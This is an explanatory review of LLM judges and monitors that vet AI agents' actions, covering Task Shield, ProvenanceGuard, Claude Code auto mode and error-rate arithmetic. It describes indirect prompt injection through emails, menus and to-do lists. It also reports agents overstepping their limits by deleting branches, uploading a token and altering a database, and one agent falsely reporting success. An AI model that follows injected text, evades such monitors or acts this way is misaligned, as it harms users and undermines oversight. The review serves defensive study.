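# How reliable are LLM judges of AI agents' actions under adversarial inputs?

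## What is an LLM judge of agent behaviour?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses the work of another system, usually another language model. A developer gives it the material to assess and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two candidates, or a pass or fail. When the other system is an AI agent, the material is a record of what the agent did, such as the web pages it opened or the payments it made, and the judge assesses whether those actions were the right ones.

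You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the thing under assessment, $C$ is whatever the developer supplies alongside it (instructions, perhaps a reference answer or a written list of requirements), and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The formula is simple, but it has an important consequence. A judge of this kind has $x$, $C$ and its general knowledge to go on, and no means of looking anything else up.

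The method comes from chatbot evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare chatbot answers and found that its preferences matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. They had tried the idea in an earlier blog post, and several other groups had tried it too, but they presented the paper as the first systematic study of it.

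### Agents and trajectories

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a browser or a payment service, over several steps. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay the electricity bill in their inbox. The agent lists the recent emails, opens the one from the electricity company and finds the amount due, $84, and an account number. It calls a payment tool with those details, the tool returns a confirmation, and the agent tells the user it has paid the bill.

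The ordered record of such a run is its trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, define it as

$$\mathcal{T} = \{o_1, (r_1, a_1), o_2, (r_2, a_2), \ldots, (r_{n-1}, a_{n-1}), o_n\}$$

Here $o_i$ is what the agent observes at step $i$, $r_i$ is the reasoning it writes down, and $a_i$ is the action it takes. In the bill case, $o_1$ is the inbox, $a_1$ opens the email, $o_2$ is the text of the email, and so on up to the confirmation. For a web agent, each observation includes a screenshot, the page's code structure, and an "accessibility tree", which is a text outline of the page. The record also includes the user's goal and the agent's final reply.

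Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory, which is a record of the run, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, an agent's report that it paid an $84 electricity bill is part of the trajectory. Whether the money reached the electricity company is part of the outcome, and the trajectory may not contain good evidence of it.

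### What a judge receives and returns

Full trajectories are long, and a judge usually receives only part of one, called the judge's view. According to Lù and colleagues, designers have given judges views ranging from a list of actions alone to a second language model's summary of all the observations. The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) receives something in between: a description of its role, the goal, every action with its page address and the agent's reasoning, the accessibility tree of the final page, and the first and last screenshots.

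A judge's view determines which mistakes it can detect. In the bill case, a judge given only the list of actions sees a payment of $84 to an account number. Without the email, it cannot tell whether $84 was the amount due. If the view includes the agent's reasoning but not the email, the judge can see what the agent claimed was due but cannot check it.

Verdicts come in several formats. *AJ-Bench* (2026) prompts its judge for a written analysis followed by a single TRUE or FALSE. NNetNav, one of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested, gives a rating from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success. The *Structured Distillation* judge answers separate questions about side effects, looping, efficiency and success. The success question comes last because the designers wanted the judge to consider possible problems first. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) requires its judge to identify which subgoal each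 step served and whether the step made progress towards it, over runs of up to hundreds of steps.

The instructions also define success. The guidelines in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tell the judge to assess whether the agent achieved the main objective, whatever path it took. An agent that opens the wrong email, notices the mistake, and then pays the right bill therefore passes. The guidelines also say that further actions after completion do not cancel a success unless they undo it. Read literally, this rule passes an agent that pays the bill twice, which is one reason to ask about side effects separately.

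### Scoring finished runs and vetting actions

Developers use these judges at two points. An outcome judgment, made after the run ends, is a verdict on whether the agent completed the task. Researchers use these verdicts to compute success rates on benchmarks, select good runs as training data for new agents, and provide a reward signal in reinforcement learning. A wrong verdict distorts a published benchmark result or trains the next agent to repeat a failure, but it does no immediate harm to the user.

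A goal check assesses whether an action serves the user's stated goal before the action is executed. Google has built one into Chrome. As Parker explained in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), the agent's planning model proposes an action and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and repeated failures can return control to the user. Chrome's agent is also meant to stop and ask the user before making purchases or payments, so in the bill case a human would normally make the final decision.

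Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a related check called auto mode. It is narrower than a pure goal check because it looks for dangerous actions that the user did not authorise, so it allows harmless but useless actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August 14, 2026, and an October 22 update announced the same default for most Claude apps from the following week. The company argues that people stop reading approval prompts, since users approve 97% of them. In its own study, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, though the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may well have refused less often than they would on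 their own machines.

The information a judge can use depends on when it runs. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of single steps, reproduces the position of a judge in a live system by giving the judge the information the agent had at that step and the agent's output, but nothing from later steps. Before the payment call, a goal check can compare the payee and the amount with the request if its view includes them, but it cannot determine whether the payment will go through. An outcome judgment can use the receipt, but only after the money has been sent.

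### Why exact checks do not cover every task

When a program can read the final state directly, it is usually more accurate than an LLM judge. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with human assessments of 120 desktop runs. Hard-coded checks of the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 runs, while an LLM judge working from screenshots and the action record matched it on 95. Many of the mistakes that matter are barely visible on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

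Some mistakes are invisible in the record. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that had to turn off a user's email autoreply. The call returned without an error, and the agent reported success and quoted the stored value as proof. But it had stored text where the system expected a true-or-false value, and software commonly treats any non-empty text as true, so the autoreply stayed on. Only a database check that looked at the field's type could reveal this.

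For the electricity bill, the equivalent would be a query confirming exactly one payment of $84 to the right account. But somebody has to write that query and know the right answer beforehand. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business tasks by comparing the final database with a prepared correct version, which a real user's request doesn't come with. Even with that version, the evaluation needs extra checks for requirements that the database alone cannot settle.

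Fixed rules are also too strict. One task in WebArena, a widely used set of web tasks, asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the park's name. Lù and colleagues found that the official rules of the benchmarks they studied passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts had marked as successful. This also distorted comparisons between agents. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL ranked above GPT-4o under the rules, but experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The LLM judges, by contrast, were too lenient. Experts agreed with no more than 70% of the passes from any LLM judge, compared with 83.8% of the passes from the rules.

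Other requirements never appear in a form that code can read reliably. Wei and colleagues give the example of a diagram in which an arrow should connect two particular boxes. The file lists the arrow and the boxes, but whether the arrow connects them as intended may be clear only from the picture. They excluded 17 tasks with criteria like this from the benchmark, so the comparison of 113 with 95 covers only tasks that code could check. The checks had also been repaired, after disagreements with an LLM evaluator helped to expose bugs in them. Their agreement with humans on the comparison set rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% afterwards.

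Exact checks can also be wrong. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Chu and colleagues analysed 413 failed runs by one strong agent in simulated physical environments. In 79 of them, the agent missed a success criterion that the instruction never stated, and in 19 the check contradicted the instruction.

A more basic obstacle to goal checks is that no final state exists yet. Developers can write fixed rules for some actions in advance. Claude Code, for example, has a fixed list of read-only operations that it lets through. A rule could also cap payments at $100, but no fixed rule can establish that a bill is the one the user meant, so a person or a language model has to decide. Some newer systems, called agentic judges, can use tools to gather missing evidence before they give a verdict.

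### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge can make two kinds of error. It makes a false acceptance when it passes a trajectory or action it should have faulted, such as a payment to a stranger's account. It makes a false rejection when it faults an acceptable one, such as the correct $84 payment.

The literature often uses "false positive" instead, but its meaning depends on which class a paper treats as positive. *AgentRewardBench* treats success as the positive class, so a false positive is a failed run that the judge accepted, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge recognises. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* treats danger as the positive class, so a false positive is a harmless action that the judge blocked, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that the judge catches. Anyone comparing two papers first has to check which class each one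 treats as positive. A judge's recall on faults is the share of truly faulty trajectories that it marks as faulty.

An error rate can mislead unless readers also know how common bad actions are. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are bad. The judge catches 45 of the bad actions and wrongly rejects 95 of the 950 good ones. Its error rate is 10% on both groups, yet 95 of its 140 rejections are wrong.

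| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good actions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

This judge has 90% recall on faults and gives the right verdict on 900 of the 1,000 actions. Yet only 45 of its 140 rejections (32%) are correct, so someone who investigates every rejection will find nothing wrong about two times in three. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a judge that accepted every action would be right on 950 of them but catch no faults.

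In general, if a share $p$ of actions is bad, the judge catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the good ones, then

$$\text{share of rejections that are correct} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

With $p = 0.05$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, this gives 0.32. If the same judge checks finished runs on a hard benchmark where half of them fail, $p$ is 0.5 and the result rises to 0.9, with $r$ and $f$ unchanged. A figure measured on a test set with many failures is therefore a poor guide to how trustworthy the alarms will be in everyday use, where most actions are fine.

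When dangerous actions are rare, even a very low false rejection rate can mean that most blocks are mistaken. Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and missed 17% of actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, in a sample of only 52. As an illustration, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous in this way, the check would stop about 8 dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so roughly one block in six would be justified. That may be acceptable, because after a mistaken block the agent usually just has to try again, whereas a false acceptance in the bill case sends money to the wrong place.

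### Who can write text that reaches the judge

These calculations assume that errors are accidental and occur at a steady rate. But a judge's verdict depends on the text it reads, and people or systems with an interest in the verdict may have written some of that text.

The judge's developer writes its instructions. The user writes the request and any later messages. Third parties write much of what the agent reads. Parker mentions malicious sites, outside content embedded in ordinary pages, and user reviews. The agent writes its reasoning, its final reply and the contents of its tool calls. In the bill case, the user may have written only one sentence. Anyone who knows the user's email address can email them a convincing bill, or text aimed at the models that will read it. The agent may write that the account is the user's usual one, whether or not it has checked.

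Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the results of tool calls from what its auto mode judge sees. Without the prose, the agent cannot talk the judge into approving an action, and without the tool results, hostile text in a file or web page does not reach the judge directly. This also removes useful evidence. For example, the judge would see the request to pay the bill and a payment call with an account number, but not the email that the number came from.

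The separation is also incomplete. The agent composes the tool call, so an account number that a stranger planted in an email can still reach the judge as part of the agent's own action. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message and is labelled "user", so whatever it asks for looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the check when the work is delegated, while the judge can still compare the instruction with what the human asked for.

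## How does a judge decide whether an action serves the stated goal?

A goal check, such as Chrome's User Alignment Critic, compares one proposed action with the user's request. Whether the action serves the request, whether it is harmful, and whether the run succeeds are separate questions, and their answers can differ, as in the electricity bill example.

| What the agent does | Does the action serve the goal? | Is the action harmful? | Does the run succeed? |
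|---|---|---|---|
| Submits $84 to the right account, but the bank refuses because the balance is too low | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a weather site, then pays the bill correctly | The weather site does not | No | Yes |
| Switches off the bank's fraud alerts so that the payment goes through faster | Arguably yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays $84 to a stranger | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. It describes these agents as overeager. An overeager agent may still be working on the user's task, so a judge that checked only whether its actions served the goal could approve them. Claude Code's auto mode instead checks for dangerous actions, which Anthropic describes as irreversible, destructive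 or aimed outside the user's environment.

Some definitions deliberately combine whether an action serves the user's goal with whether it causes harm. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as aligned if it meets three conditions: the agent takes it in service of the user's instruction, it has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and it plausibly contributes to the task, directly or indirectly. The action can be inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful, as long as it is a genuine attempt.

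Researchers had people label 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 followed malicious instructions in the environment, 210 caused harm through the agent's own mistakes, and 228 were irrelevant to the task but harmless. A judge that looked only for harm would have no reason to flag those 228. These proportions are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers sought out successful attacks and inserted some of the other mistakes themselves.

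### Task Shield

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built an early system that checks only whether an agent's actions serve the user's goal. It is meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in content that an agent reads while doing its task. Such instructions can look harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to prepare the carbonara on a menu, and text in the menu leads the agent to report recipes and costs for every other dish too. A judge looking for harm would find little wrong with this, but a judge comparing the action with the goal can notice that the user asked about only one dish.

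Task Shield first uses a language model to list everything in each message that someone could act on, including nested and implied instructions, and to rewrite questions as instructions. If the user writes "Pay my electricity bill, and when is the next one due?", the list contains "pay the bill" and "find the next due date". Entries from the user's messages form the set of user tasks, $T_u$. The system then checks the agent's tool calls, and any instructions in the agent's messages or in tool outputs, against that set. The extraction is deliberately broad because the system cannot check an instruction it has not extracted.

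The check rests on a relation called ContributesTo. For a new instruction or tool call $e$ and a user task $t$, ContributesTo$(e,t)$ is true if $e$ helps to achieve $t$, given the conversation so far. The alignment condition is

$$\exists\, t \in T_u : \text{ContributesTo}(e,t) = \text{True}$$

Each of the agent's actions must help with at least one thing the user asked for. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, listing the inbox meets this condition even though that doesn't pay it, because the agent has to find the bill first.

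Jia and colleagues thought a yes-or-no answer too rigid for steps whose value is uncertain, so the judge gives a score $c(e,t)$ from 0 for an irrelevant step to 1 for an essential one. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free should score high. If the user wants to share a budget, searching recent files for it should get a middling score, since the file may not be there. The judge must also check the details of a tool call, and should give 0 to an email addressed to Bob when the user asked for one to Alice.

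The system then adds up the scores:

$$C(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} c(e,t), \qquad e \text{ is misaligned if } C(e) = 0$$

When a tool call fails Task Shield's check, Task Shield blocks it and sends the agent an explanation with a reminder of the user's tasks. The agent can then try again. When an instruction inside a tool output fails the check, the agent still receives the output, but with a warning attached.

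### What a threshold of zero lets through

No score is negative, so the sum is 0 only when every score is 0. A tool call that scores 0.05 against one user task therefore passes, just as one that scores 1 does. The finer scale affects the decision only by adding more scores that let a call pass.

Actions only weakly related to the goal can be approved. If the agent downloads a year of bank statements before paying the $84, a judge might give the download 0.2 because the statements have something to do with paying bills, and the download would go ahead. Jia and colleagues do tell the judge to give a 0 when a step is plainly unnecessary. But the sample answer in their prompt for checking instructions gives 0.5 to an instruction described as "unnecessary or unrelated" to the main task, so a judge that followed the sample would approve an instruction it had found unnecessary.

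The rule also does not assess harm separately. Switching off the fraud alerts might earn a small positive score as a step towards payment, and any positive score is enough. A second payment of the same bill looks as essential as the first unless the judge notices in the history that the first went through.

Raising the threshold would help with weak scores, but it would create a different problem because the sum grows with the number of tasks the user requested. With a threshold of 0.45, an action that scores 0.1 against each of five tasks would pass with a total of 0.5, while a more relevant action that scores 0.4 against a single task would fail. Using the highest score instead of the sum would avoid this.

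There is still a case for leniency, because agents often have to gather information before they know what to do, and a judge that blocked every uncertain step would stop them from finishing ordinary tasks.

### When the user delegates the choice of tasks

The alignment condition assumes that the user's messages contain the goals. Jia and colleagues discuss a request that fits this assumption poorly: "Complete my to-do list tasks." The agent opens the list and finds two items, paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. The user never mentioned the electricity bill, but paying it clearly contributes to completing the list.

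But the same reasoning covers anything else on the list. If the user shares the list and someone else adds a transfer to an unfamiliar account, making that transfer also contributes to completing the list. The relation covers whether an action helps with a task, but not who had the right to set the task. Task Shield partly compensates by telling the judge which tool an instruction came from and warning that instructions from tools may be untrustworthy. But the user's own to-do items also arrive through a tool, so a judge strict enough to reject the planted item may also reject the genuine ones.

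*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of request by how much the user delegates. Some specify everything, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. Others name the action but leave the details to a file, such as paying a bill. The third kind leaves even the action open, such as doing a to-do list. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the user delegated more. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the action was open, and in no more than 63.9% of cases for either of the other kinds.

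Ignoring all outside instructions would solve the security problem but make many tasks impossible. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. The user didn't mention logging in, but the agent can't buy anything without it. The paper also points out that an instruction in a site's official interface generally deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review, so the judge needs to know where the text appeared.

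Li and colleagues built 60 tasks in which the agent must follow at least one helpful outside instruction and revise its plan along the way. Without attacks, a GPT-4o agent completed 53% of them. It completed 0% with ProtectAI and 10% with PIGuard, two filters that look for injected instructions, and 0% with CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program at the start. They did not test Task Shield. Its judge could approve a request to log in during a purchase, because logging in contributes to the purchase, but nobody has shown how often it would do so on these tasks.

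### How well Task Shield worked

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. According to *PromptArmor* (2025), the benchmark pairs user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases, and compares the environment's final state with the expected state to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved.

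The strongest of the three attacks tested succeeded in 47.69% of cases (300) against an undefended GPT-4o agent, and in 2.07% (13) when the agent was protected by Task Shield, which also used GPT-4o as the judge. Task Shield also raised the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. With Task Shield in place, attacks succeeded most often in banking, at 6.25%, perhaps because an attacker's payment can look a lot like one the user wanted.

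Attack success fell sharply, but the test conditions were favourable. Each task had only one trial, and the attacks were fixed, so no attacker adjusted their text to get past the judge. Jia and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the system's weaknesses. AgentDojo also contains little open-ended delegation. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 user tasks that require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds.

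The gain in completed tasks is harder to attribute to good judgment. Simply repeating the user's request after each tool call raised GPT-4o's completion rate under attack to 67.25%, close to Task Shield's figure, although 27.82% of attacks still succeeded. Task Shield's feedback also includes a reminder of the user's tasks, so part of its benefit may come from keeping the agent focused. With GPT-3.5-turbo as both agent and judge, attack success fell from 8.43% to 0.95%, but completion under attack also fell, from 34.66% to 30.05%.

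None of these figures is the judge's own error rate, because an attack can fail when the judge blocks it, when a warning leads the agent to drop it, or when the agent would have ignored it anyway. Ning and colleagues tested the judge more directly by adapting Task Shield to their 2,264 labelled actions and comparing its verdicts with the human labels. The last column below is calculated from their published figures and the 1,264 aligned actions in the set.

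| Model used as judge | Share of misaligned actions flagged | Share of flags that were correct | Share of aligned actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.0% | 50.6% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.8% | 51.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 73.6% | 61.3% | 37% |

Flagging every action would have been correct 44% of the time, and these judges did only modestly better on that measure. This is surprising given such a lenient threshold, and it suggests the judges must have given many reasonable actions no credit.

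The change of setting probably explains some of this. Task Shield was designed for tool calls with readable names and arguments, whereas Ning and colleagues' agents mostly click and type, and it is much harder to tell the purpose of a click at a particular point on the screen. But the setting can't explain all of it, because the researchers' own checker did better on the same actions. Before deciding, it looks for planted instructions on the screen, interprets the action and predicts its consequences. With the same four models, between 73% and 90% of its flags were correct, and it caught between 63% and 86% of the misaligned actions.

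Task Shield also offered less protection in their live tests, where it reduced attack success against a different agent, OpenCUA-72B, from 32% to 22%. The AgentDojo result therefore does not hold for agents in general.

### ProvenanceGuard

Task Shield leaves the meaning of "contributes" largely to the judge. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a system meant to make the decision more explicit. It approves an action only if it can trace the action to evidence in the context, which consists of the user's request $q$, the tool documentation $D$ and the history $h$ of earlier tool calls and results. It checks for three kinds of mistake.

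**The wrong tool.** A user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent chooses a tool that sends money. For a tool $t$ to be justified, there must be a documented function $d$ and a subtask $s$ such that

$$\text{SpecifiedBy}(t,d) \land \text{ContributeTo}(s,q) \land \text{RelevantTo}(d,s)$$

A subtask is a piece of work small enough for one tool call. Sending money is relevant to the subtask "send Daniel $30", but that subtask does not contribute to the user's request.

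**An ungrounded argument.** Here the agent picks the right tool and fills in the wrong details, for instance $300 where the user said $30. The arguments $a$ must be suitable for the subtask, and each value $v$ for a parameter $p$ must come from some piece of evidence $e$:

$$\text{CanAddress}(d,a,s) \land \forall (p,v) \in a\ \ \exists\, e \in E(q,h) : \text{DerivedFrom}(p,v,e)$$

The evidence doesn't have to contain the exact value if the agent can derive it. For example, the agent can calculate $1,700 from two months' rent at $850 a month. Some arguments, such as the body of an email, are supposed to be new, so ProvenanceGuard exempts them and cannot detect whether the agent has written something the user would object to.

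**An unjustified reading of an unclear request.** A user asks the agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it. The user might equally have wanted to decline it. An action fails this test if the context supports a different action just as well:

$$\neg \exists\, (t',a') \not\equiv (t,a) : \text{Admissible}(t',a')$$

where an admissible action is one that passes the tests for tools and arguments.

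Unclear requests are a known problem for deployed checks too. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the check may allow some risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. In the bill case, suppose the inbox contains unpaid electricity bills for two properties and the agent pays the one for $84. Task Shield's judge would have good reason to give the payment the highest score. ProvenanceGuard should find the other payment equally well supported and stop the agent, so the user can say which bill they meant.

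The two systems would also treat the to-do list differently. Under ProvenanceGuard's definitions, the list becomes evidence once the agent has read it, so the system can trace a payment to the item about electricity. "Buy groceries" doesn't specify which groceries to buy or from which shop, so the system should ask unless the context supplies those details. Asking is safer, but a user who delegates a chore partly to avoid such questions may not welcome it.

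A language model still makes most of the individual decisions. ProvenanceGuard runs the three tests in order and stops at the first failure. It skips tools that only read information. For unclear requests, it hides the agent's proposed action and asks the model whether the context supports more than one action, so that the model doesn't just justify the agent's choice.

However, ProvenanceGuard does not fully implement these definitions. It takes the subtask from the agent's own plan and checks whether the tool suits that subtask, but does not independently check whether the subtask suits the request. If the agent misreads "request $30" and plans to send $30, the tool fits the plan and the name and amount both appear in the user's message, so the mistake may pass all three tests. She et al. acknowledge that a faulty plan can make a wrong action look justified, but they worry that a judge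 making its own plan would be slower and might reject good actions that fit the agent's plan.

The tests also don't distinguish trustworthy from untrustworthy evidence. An account number in a stranger's email has a clear origin, so the agent can use it and still satisfy the rule about arguments. She et al. limit their claims to cases without an attacker.

### How ProvenanceGuard compares with a plain judge

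She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a plain LLM judge, which received definitions of the three mistakes and gave its verdict in one step. They also tested a prompt that told the model to check for evidence but did not split the work into stages. They used 11 models and ran each method five times on every trace, their word for a trajectory. The table gives averages across the models.

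| | Plain judge | Single evidence prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: misaligned traces missed | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| WorkBench: misaligned traces missed | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: aligned traces interrupted | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: successful traces interrupted | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Asking for evidence accounts for most of the improvement in detection. Splitting the tests into stages also improves detection considerably on Agent-SafetyBench but only a little on WorkBench, where it mainly reduces interruptions.

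For some of the stronger models, ProvenanceGuard reduces interruptions but misses more misaligned traces, which the averages don't show. As a plain judge on WorkBench, GPT-5 missed only 2.3% of misaligned traces but interrupted 45.2% of successful ones. With ProvenanceGuard, it missed 7.4% and interrupted 13.2%. Many users would prefer this, even though it catches fewer mistakes. For GPT-4.1, ProvenanceGuard cut misses from 64.8% to 15.5% and hardly changed interruptions.

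The Agent-SafetyBench test set suits the method because She et al. selected cases in which agents act without necessary information, which closely matches their category of unclear requests. Two of the team labelled the traces, with good agreement, and the final set had 148 misaligned traces and 34 aligned ones. The study found no statistically significant increase in interruptions of aligned traces, but 34 traces are too few to rule one out. If only 5% of traces were misaligned, as might happen in ordinary use, about one in four ProvenanceGuard interruptions would be correct at the rates in the table.

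### What the WorkBench labels count as an error

WorkBench supplies an expected sequence of actions for each task. She and colleagues label a trace misaligned if the agent makes any change to the environment that departs from this sequence. They count the remaining traces as successful, even if the agent completed only part of the task. This gave them 62 misaligned and 326 successful traces without anyone having to judge each one, but departing from an expected sequence is not quite the same as failing to serve the user's goal.

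Suppose the expected sequence is a single payment of $84, and the agent also marks the email as paid. Few users would mind, and a sensible judge might well approve. But under a strict reading of the labelling rule, the trace is misaligned and the approval counts as a miss. Labels like this would inflate every method's miss rate.

With only 62 traces, a few such labels would noticeably change the miss rates. ProvenanceGuard's miss rate of 18.7% corresponds to about 12 misses per round. If, for illustration, six of the labels were wrong in this way and both methods approved all six traces, ProvenanceGuard's miss rate would fall to about 10% and the plain judge's from 32.4% to about 25%. ProvenanceGuard would still be ahead, but neither published rate would be a good estimate of how often the judge approves a real mistake.

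The successful traces have the reverse problem, because some of them may have succeeded by luck. In the inbox with two unpaid bills, an agent that guesses may happen to choose the one in the expected sequence, and the trace then counts as successful. A judge that stops to ask which bill the user meant is right by She and colleagues' definition, yet its question counts as an interruption of a successful trace. They recognise this and present the rate of such interruptions as a measure of the burden on users, not as a false rejection rate. The fall from 31.2% to 13.0% does mean fewer interruptions, but it could include some lucky guesses that the plain judge questioned and ProvenanceGuard let through, and the labels cannot show how many.

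The way the subtasks were inferred may also have made wrong tools harder to catch. Neither benchmark recorded the agents' plans, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 infer each subtask from the context and the agent's proposed action. A plan inferred from an action will tend to fit that action, even when the action does not fit the request. This could help explain why ProvenanceGuard improved less on WorkBench, where more of the mistakes involve tools and arguments. Testing it with plans that the agents wrote before choosing their actions would show how much difference this makes.

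## How accurate are judges on ordinary trajectories?

Outcome judgments are easier to test than goal checks, because people can review a finished run and decide whether the agent did what the user asked. Since April 2025, several groups have labelled runs this way and compared their labels with LLM judges' verdicts. Nobody was trying to mislead the judges in these tests.

### The first large tests

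Lù and colleagues collected their 1,302 runs from four agents on 351 web tasks, which ranged from posting on a forum to updating schedules in business software. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the runs, recording whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself.

The study tested 12 LLM judges. The most precise judge used GPT-4o, and 69.8% of the runs it passed were actually successful (its precision). It passed 83.1% of all successful runs (its recall), so it wrongly failed about 17% of them.

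Together, the two measures show how far a judge distorts an agent's success rate:

$$\frac{\text{success rate according to the judge}}{\text{true success rate}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For every 100 successful runs, the GPT-4o judge passes 83, and it also passes 36 failed runs, so it reports 119 successes, 19% too many. NNetNav, with a precision of 52.5% and a recall of 82.4%, reports 157. The benchmarks' official rules undercount successes, reporting only 67.

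A judge can also get the total nearly right while getting many individual runs wrong. One example is AER-C, an earlier judge that reads the agent's reasoning and actions along with a caption of the final screenshot. For every 100 runs that succeed, it passes 106 runs, of which 72 succeeded and 34 failed. That would be good enough for estimating an average success rate. But if a developer used it to select training data, about a third of the selected runs would be failures.

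Side effects were much harder to judge. Only about 7% of GPT-4o mini's side-effect flags were correct, and it caught between 32% and 76% of the runs that had side effects, depending on which view of the run it was given. GPT-4o mini is a small model, so stronger judges may do better.

Human labels were an improvement on WebArena's official rules, which mark many successful runs as failures. Lù and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pan and colleagues in which the best judge agreed with those rules 80.6% of the time. Some of that judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts.

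In the same month, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers doubted reports that agents could complete about 90% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a popular web benchmark. On the 300 tasks, the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded 61% of the time. They attributed the gap partly to WebVoyager's easy tasks, since an agent that only searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample. They also attributed it to WebVoyager's LLM judge, which often disagreed with people.

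Their replacement, WebJudge, first lists the requirements in the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the screenshots that reach a threshold. Finally, it gives a verdict based on the task, the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions. It does not read the agent's final reply, because Xue and colleagues found that replies often contained false claims.

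WebJudge agreed with people on about 85% of runs, and its estimates of agents' success rates were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The error in the estimates is much smaller than the rate of disagreement because false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel out.

*StructAgent* (2026), which presents a system for running agents on long computer tasks, compares the verdicts of a judge modelled on WebJudge with those of people on 150 runs. The judge agreed with people on 129 runs, wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14. It was wrong on 14% of runs, but its estimate of the agent's success rate was only 4.7 points too low because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out.

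The paper calls this judge conservative because it falsely accepted only 7 of 150 runs (4.7%). But the 150 include successful runs, which can't be falsely accepted. The judge's error rate on failed runs alone would be 14% if 50 runs had failed, or 7% if 100 had.

### Thirty judges on phone tasks

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* presents MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 runs by four agents on Android tasks. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, two to four per run, and marked 492 as successes and 439 as failures. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

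The most accurate judge was also one of the simplest. Gemini 3 Flash received the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots, and returned a verdict. Based on the published figures, it marked about 4% of the successful runs as failures and about 15% of the failed runs as successes.

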